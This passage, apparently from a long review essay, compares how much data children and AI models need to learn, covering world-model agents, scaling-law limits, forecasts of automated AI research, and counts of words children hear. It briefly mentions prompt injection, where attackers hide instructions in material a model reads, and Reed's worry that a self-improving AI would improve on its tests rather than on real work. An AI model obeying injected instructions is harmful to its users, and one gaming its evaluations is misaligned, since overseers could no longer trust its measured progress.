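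normalised score = (program's score − score of random play) ÷ (human score − score of random play)

A score of 1 therefore matches the human benchmark. After about two hours of play per game, the program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. SimPLe, a 2019 program that also learned to predict the game, had a mean of only 0.44 after the same amount of play. Better methods alone can therefore produce large gains from a fixed amount of experience.

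A few very large wins raise the mean, however. The program scored about 62,000 on Asterix, where the human score is 8,500. But it scored only 100 on Private Eye, where the human score is nearly 70,000, and zero on Freeway. According to the essay, the human score is higher than that of every program in the comparison on nine of the 26 games. Most of these games require long exploration with few rewards, and prior knowledge should help a person most in such games.

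Programs can also get such results without imagination. BBF, which does not plan ahead in a learned model, reached a mean of 2.25, though its median was lower, at 0.92. It used a larger network and trained on its past experience more often. Both approaches use more computation on the same two hours.

#### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer 4 goes further by learning to play Minecraft without playing the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the next video frames, then to imitate the players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation of the game.

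Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier program had found a diamond after learning only from recordings. VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, made sticks in 53% of episodes but got little further.

Hafner and colleagues describe this as beating VPT with 100 times less data. But a program they trained only to imitate the relevant parts of the same recordings also did better than VPT, so part of the improvement must come from more accurate data and a newer design rather than from imagined practice. Practising in imagination then raised success rates further, especially for the hardest items, and made the program faster.

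Dreamer 4's use of unlabelled video is more promising for data efficiency. Given the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it still learned most of what it could learn about how actions change the scene when given them for every hour. It had apparently learned much about the game just by watching, as a child might. Dreamer 4 is much more efficient than VPT, but it is still much less efficient than a person. Its 2,541 hours of video amount to more than a year of full-time play, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

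#### Whether rehearsal counts as data

Byrnes does not dispute the results, but he repeats his objection about AlphaZero, that rehearsal adds no new information and uses up a person's learning time. He thinks these methods are useful to an engineer with plenty of compute and little data, but largely irrelevant to comparing people with machines.

He is right that rehearsal should count if the question is how much practice a learner needs. But for the supply of training data, the question is how much text or real-world experience the learner needs, and rehearsal reduces that amount. Rehearsal can explain a large gap only if the brain rehearses very fast. Eight hours of replay a night at ten times normal speed would add 80 hours of practice to a 16-hour day, a sixfold increase that falls far short of the thousandfold differences under discussion. A commenter asked whether unconscious simulation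 might run orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes said he did not find this plausible but did not have time to explain why.

It is also unclear how much language models would gain from imagined practice. The essay points out that they mostly learn from real attempts at a task, without a separate model of the world in which to practise. This may not matter for much of their current work. The commenter who asked about unconscious simulation noted that, for software tasks, running a program usually takes fewer resources and is more accurate than imagining what it would do. Imagined practice should help more where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, as in robotics.

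### The size of the brain

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. Patel puts leading models at around 5 trillion parameters, and the essay uses a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a synapse is treated as equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than these models. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so size might explain some of a child's efficiency.

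The essay also gives an evolutionary reason. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. In evolution, a short life limits experience, while a larger brain mainly requires more energy, so it made sense to build a very large network and train it on very little data. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas a 12-year-old has heard about one word for every million synapses.

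Nobody knows whether one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. One study found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron, which suggests that the brain is effectively larger than its synapse count implies. Byrnes thinks much of a neuron's complexity does nothing useful. He estimates that the brain stores 100 billion bits of information, which would be less than Llama 3.1 stores.

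#### How much an infinitely large model would save

Patel's reply avoids this problem by supposing that a model could be as large as anyone liked. According to the scaling law, even an infinite number of parameters would cut the data needed by only about ten times. The calculation starts from the formula given earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

For a fixed amount of compute, the product N × D is fixed, so a larger model means less text. The lowest loss comes at the point where a small shift from one to the other no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

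α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At this point the size term equals β/α times the data term. The two together are therefore:

A/N^α + B/D^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now let N grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, whose data term equals the whole of the old sum:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

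An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times fewer tokens than Chinchilla to reach the same loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28). With the corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues (0.348 and 0.366), the factor is about 7.1. That would reduce the training data from 1.4 trillion tokens to about 200 billion, which is still some 1,500 times what a child hears.

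Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, and the formula largely supports this claim. However small β is, the saving cannot exceed e^(1/α), which is under 20 for either value of α.

#### Testing the formula

The additive formula assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong. In their experiments at Meta, increasing size and data together reduced loss by more than the separate effects would suggest, and the old formula made its largest errors when a model had very little or very much data for its size. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

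L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The argument from size still fails with this change. Two models with the same loss must have the same sum inside the brackets, so k drops out and the limit has the same form as before. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to their two main sets of training runs, the saving is a factor of between 2.6 and 8.6.

Researchers have tested this kind of formula mostly at ordinary ratios of data to parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide compute, but that advice concerns balanced models, not very large ones trained on little data. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the DeepMind results, they left out five runs that the formula fit poorly. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than those of models trained with similar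 compute. The brain's ratio is far lower still. If anything, those runs suggest that enlarging a model under the standard recipe saves less data than the formula predicts.

#### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies only to the kind of training that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants describe, in which transformers learn to predict the next token, mostly in a single pass over ordinary text. A different training method could reduce B or increase β, and the derivation doesn't establish by how much. With the corrected exponents, a method that made the data term ten times smaller would need about 540 times less text to reach the same value of that term. Some methods already exceed the limit, as a later section explains. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation supports him if he means that people learn by a different method, but it doesn't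 show that the method has to be exotic.

The limit also depends on the starting model. The derivation assumes a model with the best balance of size and training text, but developers often train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. The corrected formula gives a limit of about 11 for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but about 170 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, because so much of the smaller model's loss comes from its size.

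The argument from size works better for cars than for chatbots. According to the essay, Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. That is several thousand times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Past a certain point, more driving data can't make up for a network that is too small, so a comparison of miles driven may reflect the hardware more than the learning method. Waymo and Tesla also train their systems in learned simulations, so a lack of imagined practice is unlikely to explain the gap.

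Commenters on Patel's essay also objected that loss may be the wrong measure. People are worse than language models at predicting the next word, so a person has no equivalent loss to compare. A small improvement in loss might also bring a large improvement in some skill, such as learning from a few examples in a prompt. Either point could mean that size helps more than the formula suggests. It is hard to say how much more without measuring how the ability to learn from a prompt changes with size when the amount of text stays the same.

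### Paying for data with compute

The LessWrong essay concludes that closing the gap will probably take more compute. Larger models need more of it to train. Replay, planning and imagined practice all require more calculation for each real example. Humans also inherit advantages that natural selection tested on countless lives over hundreds of millions of years, and developers would have to design a substitute or search for one. The author accepts that some methods save both data and compute, but expects these easier gains to run out.

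This is a reasonable forecast for the methods the essay covers. It is a weaker answer to Byrnes, because his claim is about a method nobody has found yet, and the resources known methods need are a poor guide to what an unknown one would need. The essay's list of causes is also incomplete for language. The senses seem to matter less than the raw number of bits implies, and size alone reduces the data needed about tenfold under the standard training recipe, so inborn ways of learning that no one has yet identified must explain much of the gap.

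If the author is right, developers will still need large data centres to train advanced AI, and governments will still be able to regulate it by controlling access to compute. The author is less confident about running a trained model, and thinks a human-level system might fit on a single consumer graphics card.

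## The view that the gap will be closed in time, or need not be

People who do not expect the gap to hold AI back usually rely on one of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that researchers, or AI systems doing research, will find a way for models to learn from far less data. The other is that developers can afford inefficient learning, so AI can keep advancing even if the gap does not narrow.

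### Reasons to expect a better algorithm

Arguments that the gap will close usually start from the human brain. People learn language from around 100 million words, so a learner that efficient is physically possible. Forethought, a research organisation, takes this as proof that an algorithm could match that efficiency, but one cannot infer from it how long finding one will take.

Developers have only recently had much reason to look for ways to improve data efficiency. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a 2025 discussion in which OpenAI staff talked about training that model. They said that compute was the main constraint up to GPT-4, so the research went into compute. With GPT-4.5 they became "much more data bound" in some respects, and they expected a new stage of research in which 10% or 20% improvements in data efficiency would add up. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*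 reports the team's estimate that models were about 100,000 times less data-efficient than people. Closing that gap would take about 63 separate improvements of 20%, or 121 of 10%, even if their effects multiplied. Small gains could therefore matter a great deal commercially and still leave most of the gap open.

Investors are now funding larger attempts to close the gap. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco company, founded in late 2025, that is looking for ways to train AI with less data and compute. It raised $1 billion in October 2026 at four times its January valuation, with no product on sale. Its co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. Some of the company's work aims to get more out of Nvidia's chips, which would save compute without improving data efficiency. The investment shows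 that the incentive has changed, but not that anyone has found a more data-efficient algorithm.

AI systems are also taking on more of the research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, compares models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. That time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by May 2026. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours. This growth adds a lot of research labour, but it was in software tasks, for which models have unusually plentiful training data.

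### From automated research to efficient learning

Forethought's September 2026 essay puts these points in sequence. In the first phase, companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Forethought defines this as the point when a company would make a year's worth of progress as quickly with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

AI could reach this point while still learning inefficiently, because it would have other advantages, such as speed, breadth of knowledge and the ability to run many copies. Human researchers would go on doing the parts of the work for which little training data exists. Forethought guesses that the two together might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour accounts for about half of software progress and compute for the rest, the speed-up is:

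10^0.5 ≈ 3

Software progress would then be about three times as fast, and AI progress overall about twice as fast, since it also depends on hardware.

In the second phase, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software, and each generation speeds up work on the next while the amount of compute stays roughly constant. Forethought doesn't think a shortage of text would stop this, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Its forecast extrapolates past software progress, which it describes as getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. This is a weak point, because compute efficiency can improve without data efficiency improving, and Forethought says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has risen. The past trend is therefore better evidence that training will need less compute than it is that training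 will need less text.

Forethought sees four routes to an efficient learner:

- **Better training from scratch.** Forethought is unsure that this alone would reach human efficiency.
- **Better in-context learning.** Models would need to store what they learn on the job as internal states instead of words, which might take a change as large as the transformer.
- **Synthetic data.** An AI would generate practice material from a small amount of real data, much as EfficientZero and Dreamer do.
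- **A new paradigm.** Many AI researchers would search in parallel for an alternative to current deep learning.

In the final step, the algorithm learns kinds of work done outside the data centre. Learning algorithms transfer better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. The transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it for abstract mathematics. Companies could do better than evolution by testing for transfer directly. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, see whether it also learns accounting software or *World of Warcraft*, and revise it until it does.

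The examples of AlphaZero and the transformer do not fully support Forethought's argument, because an algorithm can work in many fields without being data-efficient in any of them. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for several games but needed millions of practice games for each, and transformers need a great deal of data in every field. Some methods are efficient because they build in assumptions that suit one kind of problem, as convolutional networks do for images, and that efficiency may not carry over to other problems. Human learning is the better example, since people quickly learn many things that evolution never prepared them for.

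### The paradigm tax

Forethought concedes that AI researchers who learn inefficiently would have trouble using their own discoveries. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials, answers and programs that use the idea in different settings, rather than from the paper that introduced it. A new technique would have no such literature, and a few AI-written papers would not make up for that. AI could match human researchers at using existing methods, invent the next one, and then be worse than them at using it. Forethought calls this loss of ability the paradigm tax.

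If there are too few examples of an unfamiliar technique for a model to learn it well, a company could have AI write a large and varied set, or improve how models learn from small amounts of material. Either would take time and compute, and models often learn less well from text written by AI than from text written by people. The company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would then have fewer ideas to explore.

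Data quality poses a similar problem. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and software that people have built. To train a model that surpasses the best humans, AI would have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about each one for much longer.

Forethought expects both problems to slow the explosion, but expects it to keep accelerating. For example, AI might otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step took 50% longer, the first stage would last six months and the second six weeks, so the second would still be much quicker. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

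This reasoning assumes that the tax is about the same at each step, but it could rise at first. An early invention might be a variation on the transformer, so the existing literature would help explain it, but a later one might have little in common with anything people have written about. The tax would shrink only when AI learned efficiently, so it would be highest during the search for an efficient algorithm, and the rest of the forecast depends on that step.

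### A possible circle

A reader of Forethought's essay took this worry further. Research depends on taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running, and taste comes from experience. As a field moves on, old experience becomes less useful and researchers need new experience. If AI gains it too slowly, it may be unable to discover how to make AI more data-efficient unless it is already more data-efficient itself. Patel left open whether this is so. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weaker at inventing new paradigms.

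Forethought replies that humans could supply the taste for as long as AI lacked it. It adds that no human will have ten years' experience with a new technique either, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at the same time.

Data efficiency also has an advantage as a research subject, because a computer can score many of the experiments. It can train two models on the same text with different methods and compare their losses on unseen text. With enough trials, AI systems may not need excellent taste to find improvements of this kind, just as they did not need human-like data efficiency to make discoveries in mathematics. The scores are less reliable for judging a radically new learner, whose first versions might do worse than a well-tuned transformer. Someone would have to judge that the idea was worth pursuing anyway, so the circle is harder to dismiss in that case. Testing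 whether a small success holds at full scale would also take a lot of compute.

### Spreading the cost of training

The second claim does not depend on any of these discoveries. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that teaching a skill to a model is far less efficient than teaching it to a person, but argues that it can still pay. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never finish, and even a trained programmer can work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions:

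cost per use = (cost of teaching the skill ÷ number of uses) + cost of running the model once

As an invented example, suppose teaching a person a task costs $100,000 and the person then performs it 10,000 times. The training adds $10 to the cost of each use. If teaching a model costs $1 billion, or 10,000 times as much, and customers use the skill a billion times, the training adds only $1. Patel takes the companies' fast-growing revenue as a sign that such skills are already very valuable.

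The result depends on how often the skill is used. If only one firm needs it, and uses it 10,000 times, the same $1 billion adds $100,000 to the cost of each use. The argument therefore holds for common tasks, such as drafting standard documents, but not for knowledge particular to one workplace, unless the model can learn it cheaply. Patel also thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike those in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

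Developers also cannot always buy the data quickly. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI developers. To train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the company needs expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre warned that rushing the work would produce "slop". Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, was more optimistic, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way".

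High revenue would help the supply of text only indirectly. It can pay for expert examples and practice environments, but it cannot add to the text that people have already written, so developers would have to rely increasingly on data made for training.

### Skills with no record to learn from

A more basic objection is that for most skills the right data does not exist at any price. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that excels at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its tests without getting much better at real work.

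In Reed's view, a learner needs practice to become good at most things, but for most tasks companies have descriptions, commentary and advice instead. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Text about negotiation is rarely a record of someone negotiating, and Reed compares learning from it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He argues that better data efficiency would not help, since even a learner a thousand times as efficient needs some relevant data. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have to spend tens of billions of hours producing the material to train today's coding models. He thinks the training material for most other skills still has to be produced in this way.

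Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI needs access to the real task to check whether it is improving. On SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Other information, such as whether customers will want a product, exists only once people make their choices. Reed applies the same reasoning to Forethought's central step and asks how researchers in a data centre could tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems.

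Forethought's plan to test algorithms on very different digital tasks, and on a few real ones, is a reasonable answer to that last question. Reed's claim about zero data is also too strong. People who read the rules of a board game and some advice usually play tolerably after a few games, so descriptions help an efficient learner, but people still need those few games. An efficient algorithm would shorten the practice a new job requires without removing it. Some feedback is also slow however well the learner uses it, as when a company's strategy takes years to succeed or fail.

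The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much real experience AI would need and how fast companies could collect it. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. That is several whole careers and would be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but a learner a thousand times less efficient would gain only about as much from it as a person does from four months on the job. This second phase of data collection depends heavily on the success of the earlier search for an algorithm.

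Companies may also refuse to share their records, since an AI trained on them could help competitors. Forethought expects many to agree to deals in which the resulting AI works only for them, and guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail. He thinks such delays could add several years to the process. If he is right, companies may have to automate one industry at a time, and businesses with detailed records of their own work will have strong bargaining power.

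## How many words children hear and how many models read

All three views assume that models read far more language than children hear, but the size of the gap is harder to determine. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million, and the companies with the most capable models do not disclose how much text they train them on.

### Three ways of counting

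Betty Hart and Todd Risley made the best-known early estimate of how many words children hear. They recorded 42 American families at home for an hour a month, starting when the children were infants, and transcribed what everyone said. *Betty Hart* (2021), a tribute from their book's publisher, Brookes Publishing, gives a range of 600 to 3,000 words an hour. Hart estimated that by age four some children had heard 13 million words and others 45 million, or about 9,000 and 31,000 words a day.

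The low figure comes from only six families on welfare. *The Early Catastrophe*, Hart and Risley's AFT article, also reports on 13 professional and 23 working-class families. The method probably inflated the totals. Hart and Risley often visited in the early evening, when families talk a lot, and assumed the same rate for a 14-hour day. Some parents may also have talked more because a researcher was in the room.

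Wearable recorders avoid most of these problems. The child carries a small device in a pocket all day, and software called LENA estimates how many words adults speak clearly nearby. WBGO (2018), an American public radio station, reported on a near-repeat of Hart and Risley's study that used LENA with 329 families. The children, aged two months to four years, heard an average of about 12,700 adult words in a 12-hour day. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 3,000 more words a day than the others, which adds up to about 4 million by age four. Hart and Risley had put the difference between rich and poor at about 30 million. In the newer data, a difference that large appears only between the most talkative 2% of families and the quietest 2%, which differed by about 20,500 words a day.

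Other samples give somewhat different averages. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds heard a mean of 17,267 adult words a day, with a range from 4,228 to 34,418. Some of that range may come from day-to-day variation rather than lasting differences between homes, since counts taken four weeks apart among the 329 families had a correlation of only 0.44.

*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) uses the broadest LENA data set, which covers 12 countries and includes farming and foraging communities. It counts adults' vocalisations per hour instead of words, so its results don't convert directly into words a day. Children who heard 100 more adult vocalisations an hour produced about 27 more of their own. This is a correlation, and talkative children may also draw more speech out of adults. The mother's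 education did not explain how much adult talk a child heard.

#### Recording almost everything

That data set has about two and a half days of recordings per child. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) recorded far fewer children for far longer in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*. They put cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants. The equipment ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days per home and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings. Families could delete anything they wished, and removed 297 hours in all.

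Software then picked out the minutes in which someone was speaking near the infant and transcribed them from the microphone with the strongest signal. The researchers have done this for eight children so far and used the transcripts to train a model. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports transcripts of roughly 6 million to 27 million words per child, over a median of 960 recording days. The largest transcript is almost as long as all the English in CHILDES, the main public archive of children's conversations. That English material totals about 29 million words, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026).

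Dividing these totals by 960 days gives about 6,000 to 28,000 words a day. The low figure may be an underestimate, because one child has only 495 recording days. If the smallest transcript is that child's, the rate for that child is about 12,000 words a day.

These are still estimates. The equipment missed everything said outside the home or in rooms without a microphone. About a quarter of the minutes the software selected did not contain both the infant and speech. The software also picked up only 59% of the words in a human transcript of the same audio, but a second human transcriber picked up only 55%. Even careful listeners disagree about what was said in a noisy home, so an exact count may not be possible.

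Near-continuous recording therefore gives daily totals similar to those from cheaper methods. Its main advantage is that it captures which words a child hears. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues found that the frequency of particular words varied widely between homes, and that occasional recordings missed these differences.

### From words a day to words by age

A child's total is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Frank's 2023 paper puts the rate between about 100,000 words a month for children who hear little language and about a million for those who hear a lot. The table combines these bounds with the two LENA averages.

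| Daily rate | By age 3 | By age 5 | By age 12 | By age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 words (Frank's lower bound) | 4 million | 6 million | 14 million | 22 million |
| 12,700 words (average of 329 families) | 14 million | 23 million | 56 million | 84 million |
| 17,300 words (average of 84 two-year-olds) | 19 million | 32 million | 76 million | 114 million |
| 33,000 words (Frank's upper bound) | 36 million | 60 million | 144 million | 216 million |
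| 33,000 words, plus heavy reading from age 6 | 36 million | 60 million | 204 million | 336 million |

The later columns are less reliable because most of the recordings stop by age four. At school, children also hear teachers and classmates, and nobody has recorded whole days of an ordinary childhood up to 18.

The BabyLM organisers estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 12, or no more than about 23,000 a day. That is well above both averages but below Frank's upper bound, so it is a reasonable ceiling for most children, though not for those in the most talkative homes.

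*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Frank's view that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words. A child who hears 12,700 words a day reaches 10 million at about two years and two months, but 30 million only at about six and a half, long after most children speak in sentences. The lower end of Frank's range is therefore more realistic for an average child.

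### What counts as input

#### Overheard speech

LENA counts every clear adult word nearby, whether or not the speaker is talking to the child. If children learn mainly from speech addressed to them, these totals are too high and the gap is wider than it looks. Bergelson (2019) found that speech to the child makes up a growing share of the total as children get older, because they hear less talk between adults.

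Some evidence suggests that overheard speech contributes little to vocabulary. Weisleder and Fernald recorded 29 toddlers from low-income Spanish-speaking families in the United States. The amount of speech addressed to a child was related to the child's vocabulary, but the amount of overheard speech was not. With so few children, however, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

Infants can learn some words without anyone addressing them. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) studied infants learning Tseltal, a Mayan language spoken in southern Mexico, in communities where adults rarely talk to infants. The infants knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing them. The study does not establish how much grammar infants learn this way, but counts of the words children hear should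 still include overheard speech, even if children learn more from a word said to them.

#### Other children and poorer homes

LENA's adult word count also leaves out speech from siblings and playmates. Bulgarelli (2026) points out in *Beyond adult speech* that most research on children's input omits it too, although children around the world regularly spend time with other children. The undercount is probably largest in societies with high birth rates, where older children often look after younger ones.

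Estimates of how many words poor children hear have also changed. WBGO describes a study of five poor and working-class communities whose authors called it a failed replication of Hart and Risley. The lowest-income children in South Baltimore heard 1.7 times as many words an hour as Hart and Risley's poorest group. Frank's lower bound may therefore apply to fewer children than the older research implied.

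#### Sign language

Audio recorders don't capture signs, so there are no comparable daily totals for deaf children. Deaf children take in signs only while looking at the signer, so they can't pick up a conversation in the next room as hearing children can. For this reason, deaf children with signing parents probably receive less language than hearing children, which fits Patel's argument about deaf people, but nobody has measured how much less.

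#### Reading

Reading adds to the total from about age six, and the amount varies widely. Frank estimates that someone who reads two or three books a week, of about 100,000 words each, takes in about 10 million words a year. Counting speech as well, such a reader might have taken in 400 million words by age 20. A child who reads for 20 minutes a day at 150 words a minute adds only about 1.1 million words a year.

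Whether to include reading in a count of the words a person has encountered depends on the ability being studied. Children speak fluently before they can read, and people who never learn to read still learn to speak, so estimates of the input needed to learn a first language can leave reading out. But reading matters a great deal for vocabulary and for knowledge of subjects such as history, which people learn partly from books.

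### How much models read

Training sets have grown more than a hundredfold since 2020. The table divides tokens by 1.3 to get words.

| Model | Tokens used in pretraining | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 300 billion | 230 billion |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 15.6 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 28 trillion |

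The word counts are rough because they assume 1.3 tokens per word, which is an average for English prose. Developers also train models on many other languages and on computer code, which a child learning English doesn't hear. Both can need more tokens per word. A count of English text alone would be lower for every model in the table.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how much text their leading models are trained on. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 but stopped with GPT-4 in 2023. Frank noted that year that many companies kept the size of their training sets secret, and that a leak had put one commercial model's training set at 3.6 trillion tokens. Recent figures therefore come mostly from companies that release their models for anyone to download. For the most capable models, outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of words read to words a child hears.

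Published token counts can measure different things. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which is the size of the data set OpenAI assembled, while the table gives 300 billion, which is the amount of text the model processed in training. OpenAI went through some parts of the data set several times and used less than half of others. Many developers do not say how much text they repeated.

### How the choices change the ratio

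The next table shows how much the ratio depends on these choices. Each figure divides the model's text by the person's language input.

| Person | Model and what to count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20, 400 million words | GPT-3, words processed | 600 |
| Keen reader aged 20, 400 million words | GPT-3, words in the whole data set | 1,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20, 400 million words | Llama 3.1, words processed | 30,000 |
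| Child aged 12, 100 million words | Llama 3.1, unique words if training had made four passes (an invented case) | 30,000 |
| Child aged 12, 100 million words | Llama 3.1, words processed | 120,000 |
| Child aged 12, 100 million words | Llama 3.1, tokens processed | 156,000 |
| Child aged 12, 100 million words | Qwen3, words processed | 280,000 |
| Average child aged 3, 14 million words | Llama 3.1, words processed | 860,000 |
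| Average child aged 5, 23 million words | Qwen3, words processed | 1.2 million |

A more extreme comparison is between a five-year-old at Frank's lower bound, who has heard 6 million words, and Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 6 million times as many. Counting tokens for the model but words for the child inflates every ratio by about 30%, a small error. The choice of model affects the ratio most, followed by the choice of person.

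No reasonable way of counting makes the two amounts similar. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was trained on hundreds of times more language than even the best-read adult in the table took in. People who attribute most of the gap to an unequal comparison must therefore explain it by inborn knowledge and what children see and do, not by miscounted words. Children at Frank's lower bound hear about a tenth as much language as those at the upper bound, and he notes that they can still reason about unfamiliar tasks. Human learning evidently works with very little language, though this could be due to a better learning method or a better starting point.

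The ratios don't prove that models lack a learning method that humans have either, since the learners being compared did not reach the same abilities. A better measure of how much language a learner needs to become fluent would compare a child of about five with the model that reaches the same ability on the least text. For grammar, Zhang and colleagues' models came close to human test scores after 100 million words, which is only about four times what an average five-year-old has heard and less than a keen reader has taken in by adulthood. The fourfold figure is only rough, because a five-year-old might not match adults on that test.

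For knowledge and reasoning, an adult is a better comparison than a child, and the count should include reading. Frank's figure for literate adults, a gap of at least three orders of magnitude, does include it. With recent open models, the gap has grown to between four and five orders of magnitude.

Repeated text should count when estimating how much practice or compute a learner needs. When estimating the supply of training text, only unique tokens matter, and the child's age makes no difference.

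## What models learn from recordings of children's lives

Training a model on one child's experience tests whether the data-efficiency gap comes from the data or the learner. If the model learns what the child learned, developers may be using the wrong data. If it learns less, the gap more likely comes from how models learn and what is built into them before training. So far, models trained on home recordings have learned speech sounds, the forms of many words, the names of some common objects and some grammar, but almost nothing about the world.

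### Finding words in a stream of sound

Written text separates words with spaces and spells them the same way each time, but an infant has to find the words in continuous sound. Raviv and colleagues at Princeton tested whether a model could do this, using First 1,000 Days recordings of the speech near eight of the children. They released a preprint in March 2026, and *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reported in November that *Science* had published the study.

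The researchers trained a separate model for each child, starting from random numbers. Each model has two parts:

- The encoder divides the sound into 20-millisecond units and gives each unit one of 512 labels. It learns by guessing the labels of stretches that the training program has hidden. Nobody tells it which sounds the labels should stand for.
- The decoder predicts the next label from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. If it stays confident through at least 90% of a word's length, the researchers count that as a correct prediction of the word.

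The model trained on the recordings in order, one simulated day at a time. Each day contained two hours of speech at two months of age, rising to eight hours by 14 months. The decoder learned slowly at first so that the encoder's labels could settle. After each day's speech, the model trained again on a sample of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. Every simulated week, the researchers tested it on the following week's speech, which it had not yet trained on.

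The model trained on recordings of a girl referred to as Coral learned 38 of the 39 English phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) by about 15 months. The exception was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the data. The eight models learned an average of 37.5 phonemes. The test was lenient, since a phoneme counted as learned once the labels used mainly for it covered 30% of its occurrences.

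To measure vocabulary, Raviv and colleagues used 649 single words from a standard checklist on which parents report each month which words their child understands. Coral understood 97 of them at 12 months. The reports of understanding stopped at 16 months, so the researchers extended the curve to estimate that Coral understood 632 at 24 months. By then, Coral's model had learned nearly the whole list at a similar pace, along with thousands of other words. Across all eight children, each child and the matching model reached the same vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days apart.

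#### What the match with children means

The two curves measure different abilities. A parent ticks a word when the child seems to understand it. The researchers credited a model with a word after it had correctly predicted the word's sounds 15 times. A model can do that for "banana" without having learned what the word means.

The researchers also built part of the match in timing into the models, because they used the checklists to choose three settings for each child:

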